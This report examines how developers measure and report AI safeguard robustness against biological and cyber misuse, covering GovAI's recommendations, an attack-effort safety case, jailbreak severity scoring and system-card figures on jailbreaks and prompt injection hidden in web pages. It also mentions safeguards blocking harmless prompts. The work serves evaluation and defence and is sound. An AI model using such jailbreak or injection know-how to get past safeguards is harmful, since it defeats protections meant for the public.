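GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published seven recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Two of them fill gaps in the Institute's steps. GovAI recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, and that they report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same weights may come with different safeguards on different platforms. A time to failure measured on the strictest version gives little information about the others. GovAI also wants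 standard reporting of "how easily safeguards can be bypassed", but its summary doesn't specify whether to measure this in attempts, hours or dollars.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for individual jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores two kinds of effort, the work needed to turn a known jailbreak into an attack and the difficulty of obtaining the jailbreak. On the second, a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, while one that is already public gets the full score. The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it does not account for the hours testers spent without finding one.

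Results need dates because a jailbreak's rating on the scale can change over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious before the flaw became public in December 2021. Today it would rate zero because every security scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

### A safety case built on effort

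A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The central measurement in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is attack effort. For each red-teamer, a curve shows how many harmful requests they have got the model to answer after a given time. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards.

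The curves supply the time that safeguards add to a novice's project in the model described earlier. Let E(r) be the total time spent getting past the safeguards for r requests, and let Q be the number of requests a day that a novice would make of an unguarded model. Progress that would take r/Q days without safeguards then takes

r/Q + E(r) days

with them.

The formula shows why the time to the first failure can be the wrong thing to report. Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers, at five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. A novice needs 30 days to find a universal jailbreak for one safeguard, after which every request goes through. With a second safeguard, each request needs a new jailbreak, which takes half a day to find. The first safeguard holds for 30 days and the second for half a day, yet the project takes 50 days against the first and 70 against the second. A novice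 who gives up after 60 days would succeed only against the first, even though it took longer to fail. When the harm needs many answers, a developer should also report the time to the tenth and hundredth failures.

The weak point is the end of each curve, where red-teamers have stopped and the developer has to extrapolate. Clymer and colleagues admit that this is difficult, which is one reason they want testing to continue for as long as the model is available, with testers free to look for jailbreaks on the internet and even buy them. Their template doesn't specify how many red-teamers are enough. It also bounds only the risk, so a safeguard that refused half of all harmless questions could pass.

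### What recent system cards report

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes what amounts to a survival curve. Automated attackers hold conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. For each number of attempts n, OpenAI plots how often the model gets through all n without giving unsafe help. The attackers differ from those used in training, which makes the result more informative. The tests leave out the filters that protect the model in normal use, so the curve describes one layer of the defence. OpenAI reports the number of attempts, but not the hours or computing they took.

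For attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, OpenAI gives an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stating the number of attempts with the rate is good practice, but the result doesn't show what happens after 15 attempts. If each scenario has its own fixed chance of failure per attempt, the rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 8.5%, if the remaining scenarios are immune, to about 45%, if all scenarios are equally hard to attack.

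OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor but gives no number of attempts. People who read only the overview can't tell whether that means a few more attempts or thousands. The full card is also more careful about results that show no failures. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI expanded its alignment section to warn that such results don't establish reliability across settings.

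In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the main automated test gives an attacker 400 calls to the model and lets the attacker go back and try a different approach after a block. Anthropic runs the test eight times per model. When it changed the set of tasks, it retested three older models so that the comparison used only one version of the test.

Anthropic also reports that testers at Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Under the constant-hazard rule, that puts the mean time to find one at 25 hours or more. Anthropic doesn't say how many people shared the 74 hours, so a reader can't tell how much time any one of them had to prepare. For a second company, 10a Labs, it reports more than 6,700 prompts but doesn't give the hours.

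The choice of failure event matters even more in this test. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied critical parts. Anthropic doesn't count these as failures of Fable 5.1, and expects that weaker models could do about as well without it. Counting them would give one failure per 18.5 hours. Both counts are defensible, and readers can choose between them only because Anthropic described the sessions. Similar disagreements are harder to resolve after the fact. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A definition published before the launch would have given outsiders something to check the claim against.

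Timm and colleagues come closest to a complete statement. They date their tests to the week, give Wilson intervals for the number of jailbreaks found, and list the kinds of attack they left out. For models that no attack broke, they publish a lower limit on the cost instead of calling them secure, and they include the formula and its settings so readers can check the limit.
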